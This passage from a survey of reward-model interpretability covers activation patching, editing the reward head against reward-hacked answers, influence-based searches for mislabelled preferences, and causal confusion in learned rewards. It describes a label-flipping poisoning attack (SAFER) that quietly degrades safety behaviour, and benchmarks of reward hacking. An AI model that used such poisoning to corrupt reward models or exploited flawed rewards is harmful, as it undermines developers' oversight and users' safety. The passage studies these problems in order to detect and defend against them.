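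One possible cause is how the software handles answers of different lengths. It copies the saved output only at positions that exist in both answers. If the preferred answer is longer, the copy never reaches its last token, where the reward head reads the score. Changing the last feed-forward layer at earlier tokens can't affect the score, but changing an early layer there can, because later attention layers carry the change forward to the last token. The software could therefore produce large effects in early layers and tiny ones in late layers even in a network without backups.

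The effect of 30.31 points is also suspicious, because it is almost five times the average gap between preferred and rejected helpfulness answers (6.4). The swap may have put the network into a state that no real answer would produce. The library includes a check for this, but Nadaf doesn't report using it. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites earlier work by Zhang and Nanda in which patching results varied substantially with the method and the measure.

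This is a preprint by a single author, and both of its reward models are Llama models with 8 billion parameters. The formula for the split is simple algebra and doesn't depend on the experiments. The experiments give good reason not to treat a contribution as a cause without checking, but three pairs per model are too few to show how often contribution and causal effect disagree. The 695 pairs can't show this either, because they were used only for the measurements without patching. Nadaf acknowledges the single-pair limitation and expects the disagreement to grow in larger models, though he hasn't tested this. The library is public, so others could repeat the test with pairs of equal length.

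Another of the library's tests gives weaker causal evidence than it appears to. It finds a direction in the activations for a concept such as agreement, adds different amounts of it, and measures the score. In Skywork, the score rose in a straight line for all six concepts. But by default the library adds the direction after the last layer, where the score is w · h_final + b apart from the rescaling, so the line has to be nearly straight. Its slope should also be proportional to how closely the concept's direction matches w, and in the published figures the ratio between the two is between 2.8 and 3.0 for every concept.

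### Using safety features to change the training data

The activations can also help to find out what a reward model learned from particular preference labels. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on each model's activations, three quarters of the way through the network. For every feature, they added up its activation over all the chosen answers (h⁺) and all the rejected ones (h⁻) and calculated

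s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features and keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. If a feature totals 900 in the chosen answers and 300 in the rejected ones, and C is 200, then s is 600 / 1,400, or 0.43.

Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the safety relevance of the features with the largest positive or negative values, and kept 32 with the top rating. They then gave each preference pair a safety score, which is high if the chosen answer activates the "safe" features and the rejected one activates the "unsafe" features. To test whether these scores identify the labels that matter, they reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs or removed the lowest-scoring ones, then trained new reward models. The table gives accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench, in percent. For the "reward gap" rows, they chose pairs by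 the difference between the reward model's own scores for the two answers.

| Change to the data | 1B: safety | 1B: chat | 3B: safety | 3B: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Reverse 0.5%, safety features | 83.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| Reverse 5%, safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |
| Reverse 5%, reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Reverse 5%, random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
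| Remove 4%, safety features | 94.2 | 90.8 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Remove 4%, random | 93.0 | 91.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |

Reversing about 500 labels lowered the smaller model's safety score by nine points and hardly changed its chat score. An attacker who could alter a few labels could therefore do serious damage that a test of general chat wouldn't reveal. The attack was much less effective when it used GPT-4o-mini's direct ratings of the pairs, so the features provide useful information beyond a language model's ratings of the text.

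The improvement from removing pairs is much smaller, at 1.9 and 1.6 points. It may partly be noise, since the paper's tables give two different safety figures, 93.4 and 92.9, for the same model after removing 8% of the pairs.

Some of the low-scoring pairs also look like good training data. In one, someone asks how to poison the atmosphere in a story. Annotators preferred an answer that gave writing advice to one that refused to help harm living beings or the environment. Removing such pairs could teach a reward model to favour needless refusals. Shi and colleagues don't measure this effect separately. Other low-scoring pairs are clearly worth removing, such as one where the chosen answer explains how to misuse someone's personal information.

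The features' descriptions also need caution. GPT-4o described the top feature as content that engages in or promotes harm, yet this feature is more active in the chosen answers (s = 0.59). It may respond to any discussion of harm, including refusals. Also, s measures only where a feature is active, not whether the reward model uses it. Shi and colleagues tested whether the model uses one refusal-related feature by multiplying its activation by five. The chosen answers' scores rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs.

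### Editing the reward head

Backups are less of a problem when the change is made to the reward head itself, because the head is the last step of the calculation. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *HARVE* to correct reward models without retraining them. This group, which is not the one behind SparseRM, also created RewardHackBench, which He and colleagues used to test their repaired reward models. It has 1,203 pairs of answers, each with a good answer and a "hacked" one that has a hidden flaw. Most pairs answer legal questions, and for these GPT-5-mini added a flaw such as an invented court case while keeping the length nearly the same. Law students supervised by attorneys checked the pairs.

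For each reward model, Liu and colleagues picked the three or four legal faults that it handled worst. They took the training pairs in which the model preferred the hacked answer, subtracted the good answer's final activations from the hacked answer's, and averaged the differences to get one direction per fault. The edit is

w_new = w − α × P w

where P w is the part of w that lies along these directions, and α sets the strength.

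Suppose the first of two activations represents confident wording and the second represents accuracy. The reward head is w = (2, 1), the good answer is (1, 3), and a hacked version without the necessary caveats is (3, 3). The good answer scores 5 and the hacked one scores 9. They differ only in the first number, so P w is (2, 0). With an α of 1, w_new is (0, 1), and both answers score 3. With an α of 1.25, w_new is (−0.5, 1), so the good answer scores 2.5 and the hacked one scores 1.5.

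This also holds in general. At an α of 1, the average pair that the model misranked becomes a tie, and only a higher value puts the good answer ahead. All eight selected values are above 1, from 1.10 to 2.50. The edited models therefore penalise what they used to reward, even in answers where it is appropriate. For example, a proof at (4, 3) that is rightly confident would drop from 11 points to 1 and rank below the hacked legal answer.

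The next table shows the percentage of pairs in which the good answer scored higher, averaged over the eight reward models. "Fine-tuned" models received extra training on the same 157 legal pairs mixed with five times as many ordinary ones.

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted faults | 62.3 | 69.6 | 86.2 |
| Other faults in RewardHackBench | 79.9 | 82.1 | 80.9 |
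| RM-Bench, hard part | 56.4 | 57.0 | 61.7 |

These averages are calculated from the individual results in the paper. In the text, Liu and colleagues report smaller gains from the edit (21.1 points instead of 24.0 on the targeted faults, and 2.4 instead of 5.3 on RM-Bench). They also write that all eight models improved on the other faults, but three got slightly worse. The average gain on RM-Bench depends heavily on RM-Mistral, whose score rose by 20.7 points. RM-Bench also isn't a fully independent test, because Liu and colleagues considered its results when they chose α.

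Some substantial side effects do not show in the averages. The 3-billion-parameter GRM-Llama-3.2 improved from 31.8% to 64.3% on chat but fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on mathematics. The smallest Skywork model fell from 44.2% to 37.1% on code. The directions came from few examples, some from only three pairs, so a direction can easily include something useful along with the fault.

Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy with any of the edited models. Several of the same researchers did so later in *BiasReducer*, which learns a separate edit for each attribute, such as length or confidence, and chooses which edits to apply based on how strongly each attribute affects scores on new data. Policies trained with an edited RM-Mistral were less wordy and less sycophantic than those trained with the original, and their answers were of similar quality. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, made these judgements,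 so we don't yet know whether people would agree.

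## Which human judgements caused a given score?

Explanation by example is a way to look for the training comparisons that led a reward model to give confident wording higher scores, so that someone can read them and check the labels. Editing the reward head can stop the model from favouring such wording, but it doesn't identify those comparisons.

### Following one comparison through training

Training consists of many small steps, each of which changes the model's parameters to reduce the loss on a few comparisons. The same step also changes the loss on all the others. TracInCP, one of the methods that come with Themis, uses this to estimate how much a training comparison z helped or hurt on a test comparison z′. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, define it as

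TracInCP(z, z′) = Σ_i η_i × [∇ℓ(w_i, z) · ∇ℓ(w_i, z′)]

The sum runs over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The parameters at checkpoint i are w_i, the learning rate (step size) is η_i, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss. A training step on z moves the parameters by −η∇ℓ(z), so if the step is small, the loss on z′ falls by about η times the dot product of the two gradients. A positive result means training on z reduced the loss on z′.

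Suppose a reward model has only two weights, one for accuracy and one for length. The gradient of its Bradley–Terry loss is −(1 − p) × d, where d is the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and p is the probability the model gives to the chosen answer. An auditor wants to know why the trained model prefers a long wrong answer to a short correct one. In this test comparison, the short answer is treated as the chosen one, so d is (1, −1). In one training comparison, the annotator chose the more accurate of two equally long answers, so d is (1, 0). In another, the annotator chose the longer of two equally accurate answers, so d is (0, 1).

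| | Checkpoint 1, weights (0, 0) | Checkpoint 2, weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, test comparison | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.73, 0.73) |
| Gradient, accuracy comparison | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.27, 0) |
| Gradient, length comparison | (0, −0.5) | (0, −0.12) |
| Test · accuracy | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Test · length | −0.25 | −0.09 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the accuracy comparison gets 0.1 × (0.25 + 0.20) = 0.045 and the length comparison gets 0.1 × (−0.25 − 0.09) = −0.034. The accuracy comparison made the model better at the test comparison, and the length comparison made it worse.

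By the second checkpoint, the model's scores already match the length label, so the gradient is small and the label seems fairly harmless. An auditor who used only the finished model could miss labels that harmed it early in training. Pruthi and colleagues similarly found that, for a network that reads handwritten digits, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched a step-by-step calculation better than the last checkpoint did.

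*Simfluence* (2023) points out that the formula estimates the effect of a hypothetical step on z at each checkpoint, though the program was probably training on something else at the time, and assumes that the loss changes in a straight line near that checkpoint. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate. One benefit is that two identical comparisons always get the same value, whichever came first in training. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) contrasts this with the step-by-step version.

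Pruthi and colleagues tested the method on images rather than preference data. They mislabelled 10% of the training images in a standard dataset, then ranked every image by its influence on the model's loss on that same image. This influence tends to be high for outliers. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for two older methods.

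### Looking for mistaken preference labels

One of those older methods, influence functions, starts from a different question: how would the loss change if one comparison counted slightly more in training? Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply it to reward models:

influence(z) = −∇L_val · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

L_val is the loss on a validation set, a small collection of comparisons with trusted labels. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that shows how tightly the training data as a whole constrain each parameter. A comparison has more influence on parameters that the rest of the data constrain only weakly. The sign is the reverse of TracInCP's, so a positive value means the comparison increases the validation loss.

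The Hessian is far too big to calculate. Min and colleagues trained only a small add-on to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but each gradient still had 42 million entries, and the Hessian would have had the square of that number. They instead used an approximation that needs only products of gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 comparisons, the compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation took another 92 seconds.

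For the main test, they took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness branch of HH-RLHF and planted a bias in each of two versions. They reversed 6.56% of the labels in one version to favour the longer answer, and 4.17% in the other to favour the more sycophantic one. The validation sets contained comparisons in which the better answer was concise or free of flattery. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen planted label ranks above a randomly chosen untouched one. The AUC was 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for other ways of ranking the labels and 0.5 for guessing.

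The original, unaltered labels gave more interesting results. People checked the 100 comparisons that the method ranked as most harmful and 100 random ones:

| | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The method is therefore useful for deciding which labels to check first, but deleting everything it finds would remove many correct labels. The check was also small, and Min and colleagues thank only two people for making these judgements.

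The result depends heavily on the validation set. As few as 50 comparisons were enough, but when they came from HelpSteer2 instead of HH-RLHF, the AUC for length fell to 0.620. The validation set also determines what counts as harmful. A set in which concise answers win makes labels that favour long answers look harmful, even if the annotators had good reason to choose them.

Min and colleagues also tried using influence to coach an annotator. A simulated expert, Alice, labelled 432 pairs, and a simulated beginner, Bob, labelled 8,218. Each weighted correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently. A program adjusted Bob's weights according to which of his labels made the reward model less accurate on Alice's pairs, and his agreement with her rose by 15.8%. A real beginner would have to work out what the harmful labels have in common, which is much harder than having a program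 adjust four weights.

### Rebuilding a bad answer from comparisons

An auditor may start from a bad answer without any trusted labels. For this case, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents XRLHF, a method that searches for a small set of training comparisons that together reproduce the answer inside the reward model.

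Let h be the answer's final activations, which the reward head multiplies by w to get the score. For training comparison i, let d_i be the chosen answer's final activations minus the rejected one's. XRLHF looks for comparisons whose weighted average equals h:

h = Σ ω_i d_i, where every ω_i is at least 0 and they add up to 1

The answer's score is then the same weighted average of the score gaps in those comparisons. Since training widens these gaps, Liu and colleagues argue that an answer close to such an average tends to score highly, and that the policy therefore learns to produce it.

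The selection works as follows:

1. If no weighted average of all the training comparisons equals h, replace h with the nearest point that is one.
2. Rank the comparisons by the distance between d_i and this point.
3. Add the nearest comparison to the set, then the next, until some weighted average of the set equals the point.

For example, suppose h is (1, 1) and there are three comparisons, A at (2, 0), B at (0, 2) and C at (4, 4). A and B are the nearest, and adding half of each gives (1, 1), so the program stops there. If w is (1, 0.5), the score gaps are 2 for A and 1 for B, and the answer's score is their average, 1.5.

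The sum is exact, but it doesn't show that A and B caused the score. C points in the same direction as the answer and is much longer. At the start of training, one step on C would raise the answer's score four times as much as one step on A. But the program never reaches C because C is too far away.

A second problem is that the method compares a single answer with differences between answers. Adding (1, −1) to the final activations of every answer raises every score by 0.5 but doesn't change the preferences or the differences. However, h becomes (2, 0), so the explanation now consists of A alone.

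The argument also assumes that the policy gave the bad answer because the answer scored highly, but a policy may produce a bad answer because its training didn't remove it. Liu and colleagues consider only preference data that contain misleading comparisons, so the method isn't meant for faults that come from missing data.

In one example, someone wants to look professional at a job interview in a coffee shop, and the policy recommends leggings and a loose T-shirt. XRLHF traced the recommendation to a comparison about comfortable trousers for girls, in which the annotator had chosen an answer that suggested leggings. The label looks reasonable for that question and misleads only when the reward model applies it to interviews.

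### Unlearning, and what it does to good answers

To correct the fault, Liu and colleagues first reverse the reward model's training on the selected comparisons, so that the model fits those labels worse. They then use the new reward model to train the policy on the prompts that led to bad answers. On the other prompts, they penalise the policy for departing from its earlier behaviour.

The researchers tested XRLHF on dialogues from HH-RLHF and on summaries, with four combinations of task and language model. For each combination, the policy answered 500 prompts. A separate reward model scored 24% to 29% of the answers below the threshold for a satisfactory answer, which the researchers had set by reading 50 answers. XRLHF traced the unsatisfactory answers to roughly 840 to 1,070 comparisons, a little over 2% of the reward model's training data.

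The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the new policy's answer to the one from ordinary RLHF, which used the PPO algorithm.

| Model and task | Prompts with bad answers | All 500 prompts | All 500 prompts, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B, dialogue | 79.1% | 70.8% | 39.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B, dialogue | 76.4% | 71.9% | 45.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 75.8% | 69.1% | 32.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, summaries | 80.4% | 74.1% | 40.9% |

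The policies also improved on new prompts. GPT-4 preferred 78.5% of the first model's answers to those of the language model before RLHF, up from 68.0%. Llama 2 improved the least, from 68.4% to 72.5%.

Without the penalty, good answers got much worse. Given the share of prompts with bad answers, the figures imply that the new policies won only about 13% to 29% of the time on prompts that previously had good answers. With the penalty, the same calculation gives about 67% to 72%. Liu and colleagues interpret the lower win rate on all prompts as a sign of minor damage to good answers. Some of those answers may well have got worse, but GPT-4 preferred the new ones on average.

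Liu and colleagues treat the improvement on bad answers as evidence that XRLHF found the right causes. But if answers that needed no correction improved almost as much, the extra training may have helped in some more general way, which is good for the policy but weakens that evidence. They don't report a control that unlearns the same number of randomly chosen comparisons, which would show how much XRLHF's selection contributed.

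### Turning labels into principles

An explanation that lists a thousand comparisons takes a long time to read, and a developer may want to know what a whole dataset rewards before training anything on it. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reduces a dataset to a few principles in plain words. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers using a constitution, which is a written list of principles. Inverse Constitutional AI starts with the judgements and looks for the list of at most n principles that best allows a language model to reproduce them.

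A language model reads each comparison with its label and generates principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each principle to the comparisons and picks the first answer, the second, or neither if the principle isn't relevant. The program discards principles that are wrong more often than right or apply to less than 10% of the data, and keeps the n best.

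Findeis and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, each labelled by four people. They extracted principles from 65 comparisons and tried to predict the majority choice in 65 others. GPT-4o did about as well without the principles as with them, but this is weak evidence because its default choices already tended to match the annotators' preferences. The researchers therefore reversed all the labels. GPT-4o then agreed with 27% of the held-out labels without principles and 66% with them, so the principles must contain real information about the labels. When the researchers left out the testing and filtering steps, the predictions on reversed labels were no better than chance.

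They also looked for unwanted preferences in about 13,000 comparisons from three datasets. In Chatbot Arena and PRISM, the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to almost every comparison and matched the recorded preference in 57% to 58% of those. In AlpacaEval, it matched only 52% of the time. A preference for numbered lists was stronger, at 62% to 73%, but applied to fewer comparisons.

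### Turning labels into features

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder instead of asking a language model for principles. An embedding model turns each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the method subtracts one list from the other. The autoencoder learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four are active for each pair. GPT-5 names each feature from five examples, and a smaller model uses the name to label 300 other pairs. The method drops the feature if these labels don't correlate significantly with its values. A regression then estimates how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

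The first two steps don't use the labels, so developers can check the variety of the answers before they pay anyone to compare them. These steps show which preferences a dataset could measure. For example, people can't express a preference between secular and religious advice if both answers are always secular.

Across seven datasets, the features predicted held-out choices with an average AUC of 0.672. Reward models with 3 billion parameters reached 0.766, so the features captured about two thirds of the reward models' advantage over guessing. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. The method therefore can't measure how much annotators care about correctness.

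As a further check, they used comparisons for which annotators wrote down their reasons. The reason matched at least one of the active features in 60.4% of cases, and at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features in 33.3%.

Some of the preferences are alarming. On LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The researchers found that in the strongest examples, the refusals were usually appropriate and the other answer was often unsafe. Annotators for HH-RLHF had the opposite preference, and going along with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. Developers often mix such datasets, so a single reward model may learn from both.

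Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, taking the top ten features or principles from each method on each of five datasets. Of the 50 from each, 43 from their method significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The older method missed the preference against refusals but found broader principles, such as answering the question directly. Many of these still helped predict the labels when the researchers combined both lists.

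### Would the score change without these labels?

Both summaries describe correlations. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points, even though 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centre or left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question, so people were probably rejecting irrelevant advice. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability even when someone asks about it.

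To find out whether certain comparisons caused a score, one would have to remove them, retrain the reward model and see whether the score changes. For the coffee-shop answer, this would mean training one reward model without the comparisons XRLHF selected and another without an equal number of random ones, and repeating each several times because training runs vary. Liu and colleagues decided against retraining because it takes a lot of compute and would also remove whatever the comparisons had taught the model about other prompts. Those are good reasons not to use retraining to repair a model, but they don't make it a worse test of the explanation.

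Removing comparisons one at a time wouldn't be enough to show which ones caused a score. Pruthi and colleagues point out that deleting one of several nearly identical training examples may have no effect, even if together they matter a great deal. A thousand labels that favour long answers are much like those examples, and each would look harmless on its own.

Movva and colleagues came closer to a decisive test by reversing up to 1,000 LMArena labels in which annotators had most clearly voted against a refusal, then training new reward models. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere. These labels clearly have a strong effect on safety, but reversing a label also adds an example of the opposite preference, so the experiment doesn't show how safe the model would have been without those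 comparisons. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem in part of their experiment by removing pairs instead of reversing labels.

### When an unusual label isn't a mistake

Any method that looks for labels that don't fit the rest will also find people with different tastes. In Community Alignment, most annotators preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Findeis and colleagues extracted separate principles for two groups of PRISM annotators from different parts of the world. One group's principles favoured concise answers, while the other's often asked for more detail, and neither set predicted the other group's choices well. (The groups had only 30 and 80 comparisons, with none held out, so this is no more than a possible explanation of how they differ.)

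Influence scores can't distinguish a careless label from one that reflects a different preference. With a validation set of concise answers, a label from someone who wanted more detail looks as harmful as one from someone who chose the longer answer without reading it. Checking the comparison by hand helps if one answer contains an error, but not if both are correct and the checker prefers short answers.

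Movva and colleagues kept the unusual labels and let the weight of the paragraph feature vary by annotator. With 16 conversations per annotator, this improved the prediction of that person's other choices by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but it came from a single feature, and they deliberately chose one about formatting rather than politics.

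## What does transparency add to alignment testing?

A reward model trained on error-free preference labels can learn to reward the wrong thing, and it may still predict new labels almost perfectly. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained such a model for a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. The model predicted 97.6% of new preferences correctly, yet it gave higher scores for moving the spoon behind the patient's head than for feeding the patient.

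### What ordinary tests measure

The easiest test is to set aside some preference labels before training and count how often the finished reward model scores the chosen option higher. Those labels usually come from the same source as the training data. If two features always occur together in the training data, they probably also occur together in the test data, so a reward model that relies on the wrong one still does well.

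A benchmark such as RewardBench, which uses response pairs from other sources, can show that a reward model relies on a wrong feature only if some of its pairs separate that feature from the right one. Reward models with nearly the same score can still differ widely, as the tests with one-word answers showed.

Developers can also train a policy on the reward model and watch what it does. This test is the closest to real use, but Jenner and Gleave point out three problems. Training a policy can be expensive. If the policy behaves badly, the cause may be the reward model or the policy training. Good behaviour in one environment is also little evidence that the same reward would work in another.

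### High accuracy, wrong feature

Tien and colleagues studied causal confusion (relying on something that merely accompanies what matters) in three simulated tasks: Feeding, Itch Scratching, and Reacher, where a robot arm must touch a target. They mixed random movements into the behaviour of trained robots, and a program labelled 52,326 pairs of recordings using the true reward. They trained some policies on the learned reward and others on the true one, and averaged three runs of each.

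| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New preferences predicted correctly | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of policies trained on the learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success of policies trained on the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Learned reward earned by the first group of policies | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward earned by the second group | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

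The learned reward gave higher scores to the policies that failed than to those that did the task well. Policy training had therefore worked, and the problem was the learned reward. Developers normally can't make this check because they don't have the true reward, which was used to train the successful policies.

In Feeding, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values behind it. A sensible reward for distance is −|d|, which is highest at the mouth, but the reward model learned something closer to −d. The two formulas are equal everywhere in front of the mouth, so comparing positions there can't show which is right, and more labels for movements there wouldn't correct the error. At 20 cm behind the mouth, −|d| gives −20 but −d gives +20.

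In the Reacher task, the policy folded its arm and spun instead of reaching for the target. The reward model had correctly ranked a recording of a folded arm below one that reached the target, so an auditor who tested only that pair would have missed the problem. A saliency map helped trace the behavior to the learned reward, which rose slightly with joint speed because speed and true reward were slightly correlated in the training data.

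Suppose each unit of speed adds 0.01 to the reward. If speeds in the training data go up to 5, speed adds at most 0.05, which looks negligible. But a robot that spins at 500 gets 5 extra points at every step. Tien and colleagues recognised the problem by comparing the saliency map with the speeds that the finished policy reached. The map therefore explained a failure that was already visible in the policy's behaviour. To predict the failure, an auditor would have to consider the highest speed the robot could reach.

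Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the joint speeds, greatly improved the Reacher policies. It didn't help in Feeding, where the reward model misused an input that does matter. An explanation that only listed the important inputs would therefore have looked right in Feeding.

Errors in the labels made the policies much worse but hardly affected the reward models' accuracy. Some reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Missing information had a similar effect. In a separate Feeding experiment, a reward model that had no information about the food led to a policy that brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. The policy succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had all the relevant information.

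Even a direct comparison with the true reward can mislead. EPIC measures the distance between two reward functions, ignoring differences that don't affect the best behaviour. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from clean labels when measured on the training data, but further from it when measured on the behaviour of the trained policies.

A program supplied all these labels before policy training began. In the 2017 loop, annotators would have seen clips of the spinning arm and could have rejected them. Tien and colleagues ran only a preliminary test of collecting labels this way.

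### Accepting and rejecting explanations

An auditor who could read the Feeding reward might notice the missing absolute value, much as readers of the aircraft reward tree noticed a missing distance threshold. For rewards that are harder to read, *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) has the agent explain its reward in one state at a time.

One example is a self-driving car that learns from ranked recordings. In the recordings, the driver always stops for a person walking dogs, but no dog appears alone. Several rewards fit this behaviour. One rewards stopping for people and ignores dogs, another rewards stopping only for people with dogs, a third rewards stopping for people or dogs, and a fourth rewards stopping for any object, including a plastic bag. The designer wants the car to stop for people or dogs.

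The verification works as follows:

1. The tester chooses a state from the recordings, such as a person with a dog, and asks the agent to explain its reward there.
2. The agent gives the reward and an attribution for each feature. Here the attribution shows a low weight for dogs.
3. The tester rejects the explanation, because a dog alone should also make the car stop.
4. The agent explains another reward that fits the recordings, and the tester picks the explanation closer to the intended reasoning.
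5. The program rules out the rewards that conflict with the tester's answers, selects the most probable of those that remain, and starts again until the tester accepts every explanation.

The tester can thus discover a fault that concerns lone dogs without a recording of one.

For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the ruling out follows from Bayes' rule:

P(R given D and C) ∝ P(C given R) × P(D given R) × P(R)

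R is a possible reward, D is the set of ranked recordings, and C is the tester's feedback. The Bradley–Terry formula gives P(D given R). P(C given R) is zero if R conflicts with any of the feedback, which makes the product zero.

Suppose the reward for stopping is a weight for people plus a weight for dogs, and the recordings show only that the two weights add up to 2. The agent has learned (2, 0), so it gets no reward for stopping for a lone dog. The tester prefers the explanation (1, 1). The program then rules out every pair of weights that points more toward (2, 0) than toward (1, 1), including (1.8, 0.2). But (0, 2), which ignores people, survives because it points more toward (1, 1), so the tester has to reject it in another comparison.

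Mahmud and colleagues calculate that each comparison halves the range of possible rewards on average, so seven comparisons would remove more than 99% of it. This assumes that the tester makes no mistakes and that the explanations are random. If the tester could write out the correct gradient, one answer would be enough, because the gradient of a weighted sum is its weights, but a tester who could do that could also write the reward directly.

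The researchers tested the method in five small simulated domains and averaged the results over 60 random seeds. They report no human testers, and the feedback apparently came from a program that knew the intended reward. In the three domains where the reward model was a weighted sum, the method used 128 recordings and 64 comparisons of explanations. In route planning and Coin Rush, where the reward model was a neural network, it used 1,024 recordings and 256 comparisons, and added a penalty for unwanted explanations instead of ruling rewards out.

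The table shows the average true reward in new situations. Both kinds of explanation use comparisons, and the saliency maps here are the absolute values of gradients.

| Domain | What was misleading in the recordings | No explanations | Gradients | Saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water World | Water always in the same places | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Dog Walk | Dogs always with people | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.60 | −2.00 |
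| Lava Land | No lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Route planning | Good mobile reception on roads with many accidents | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Coin Rush | Coins and enemies always the same colours | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Feedback on gradients brought the agent close to the best possible reward in four of the five domains. More recordings of the same kind couldn't have done this, because without explanations, accuracy stopped improving at 128 recordings for weighted sums and 1,024 for neural networks.

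Mahmud and colleagues conclude that every type of explanation improved performance, which is generally true of accuracy but not of rewards. In Dog Walk, saliency maps led to far lower rewards than no explanations. A saliency map without positive or negative signs shows that dogs matter, but not whether they are a reason to stop or to keep driving. *REVEALE*, an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, reports the same reversal, with a reward of −13.50 for saliency maps and −6.10 without explanations.

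The method would probably have missed the fault in Feeding. −|d| and −d have the same value and gradient when the spoon is in front of the face, so a tester who looked only at states from the recordings would accept both. The fault shows up only if someone thinks to test a state with the spoon behind the head.

### Different numbers, same behaviour

A tester may also reject a good reward because its numbers look strange. Suppose a robot can stand on square A or B, or move from B to a goal, where the episode ends. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, a factor called γ.

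Potential-based shaping assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The goal has a potential of 0. The table shows the original reward and two shaped versions. Version 1 uses potentials of −2 for A and −1 for B, and version 2 uses 0.9 for A and 1 for B.

| Move | Original | Version 1 | Version 2 |
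|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| B to goal | 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Stay at A | 0 | 0.2 | −0.09 |
| Stay at B | 0 | 0.1 | −0.10 |
| B to A | 0 | −0.8 | −0.19 |
| Average size, ignoring signs | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.08 |

The direct route from A earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 with the original reward and 1.1 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.90 with version 1. If the robot first waits at A for one step, the totals are 0.81 and 2.81, respectively. Version 1 adds exactly 2 to the total for every route from A, because the potential added on arriving at a square cancels on the next step. The best behaviour is therefore the same, although someone reading version 1 might think the designer wanted to reward the robot for standing still.

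A constant potential adds the same amount to the reward at every step. If Φ = −10 everywhere, each step gains 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. This is harmless if the task never ends, but not in this example, where reaching the goal ends the episode. The direct route would earn 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, while staying at A forever would earn 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An auditor has to know how episodes end before dismissing a constant. Preference labels for clips of equal length don't reveal the constant, because it adds the same total to both clips.

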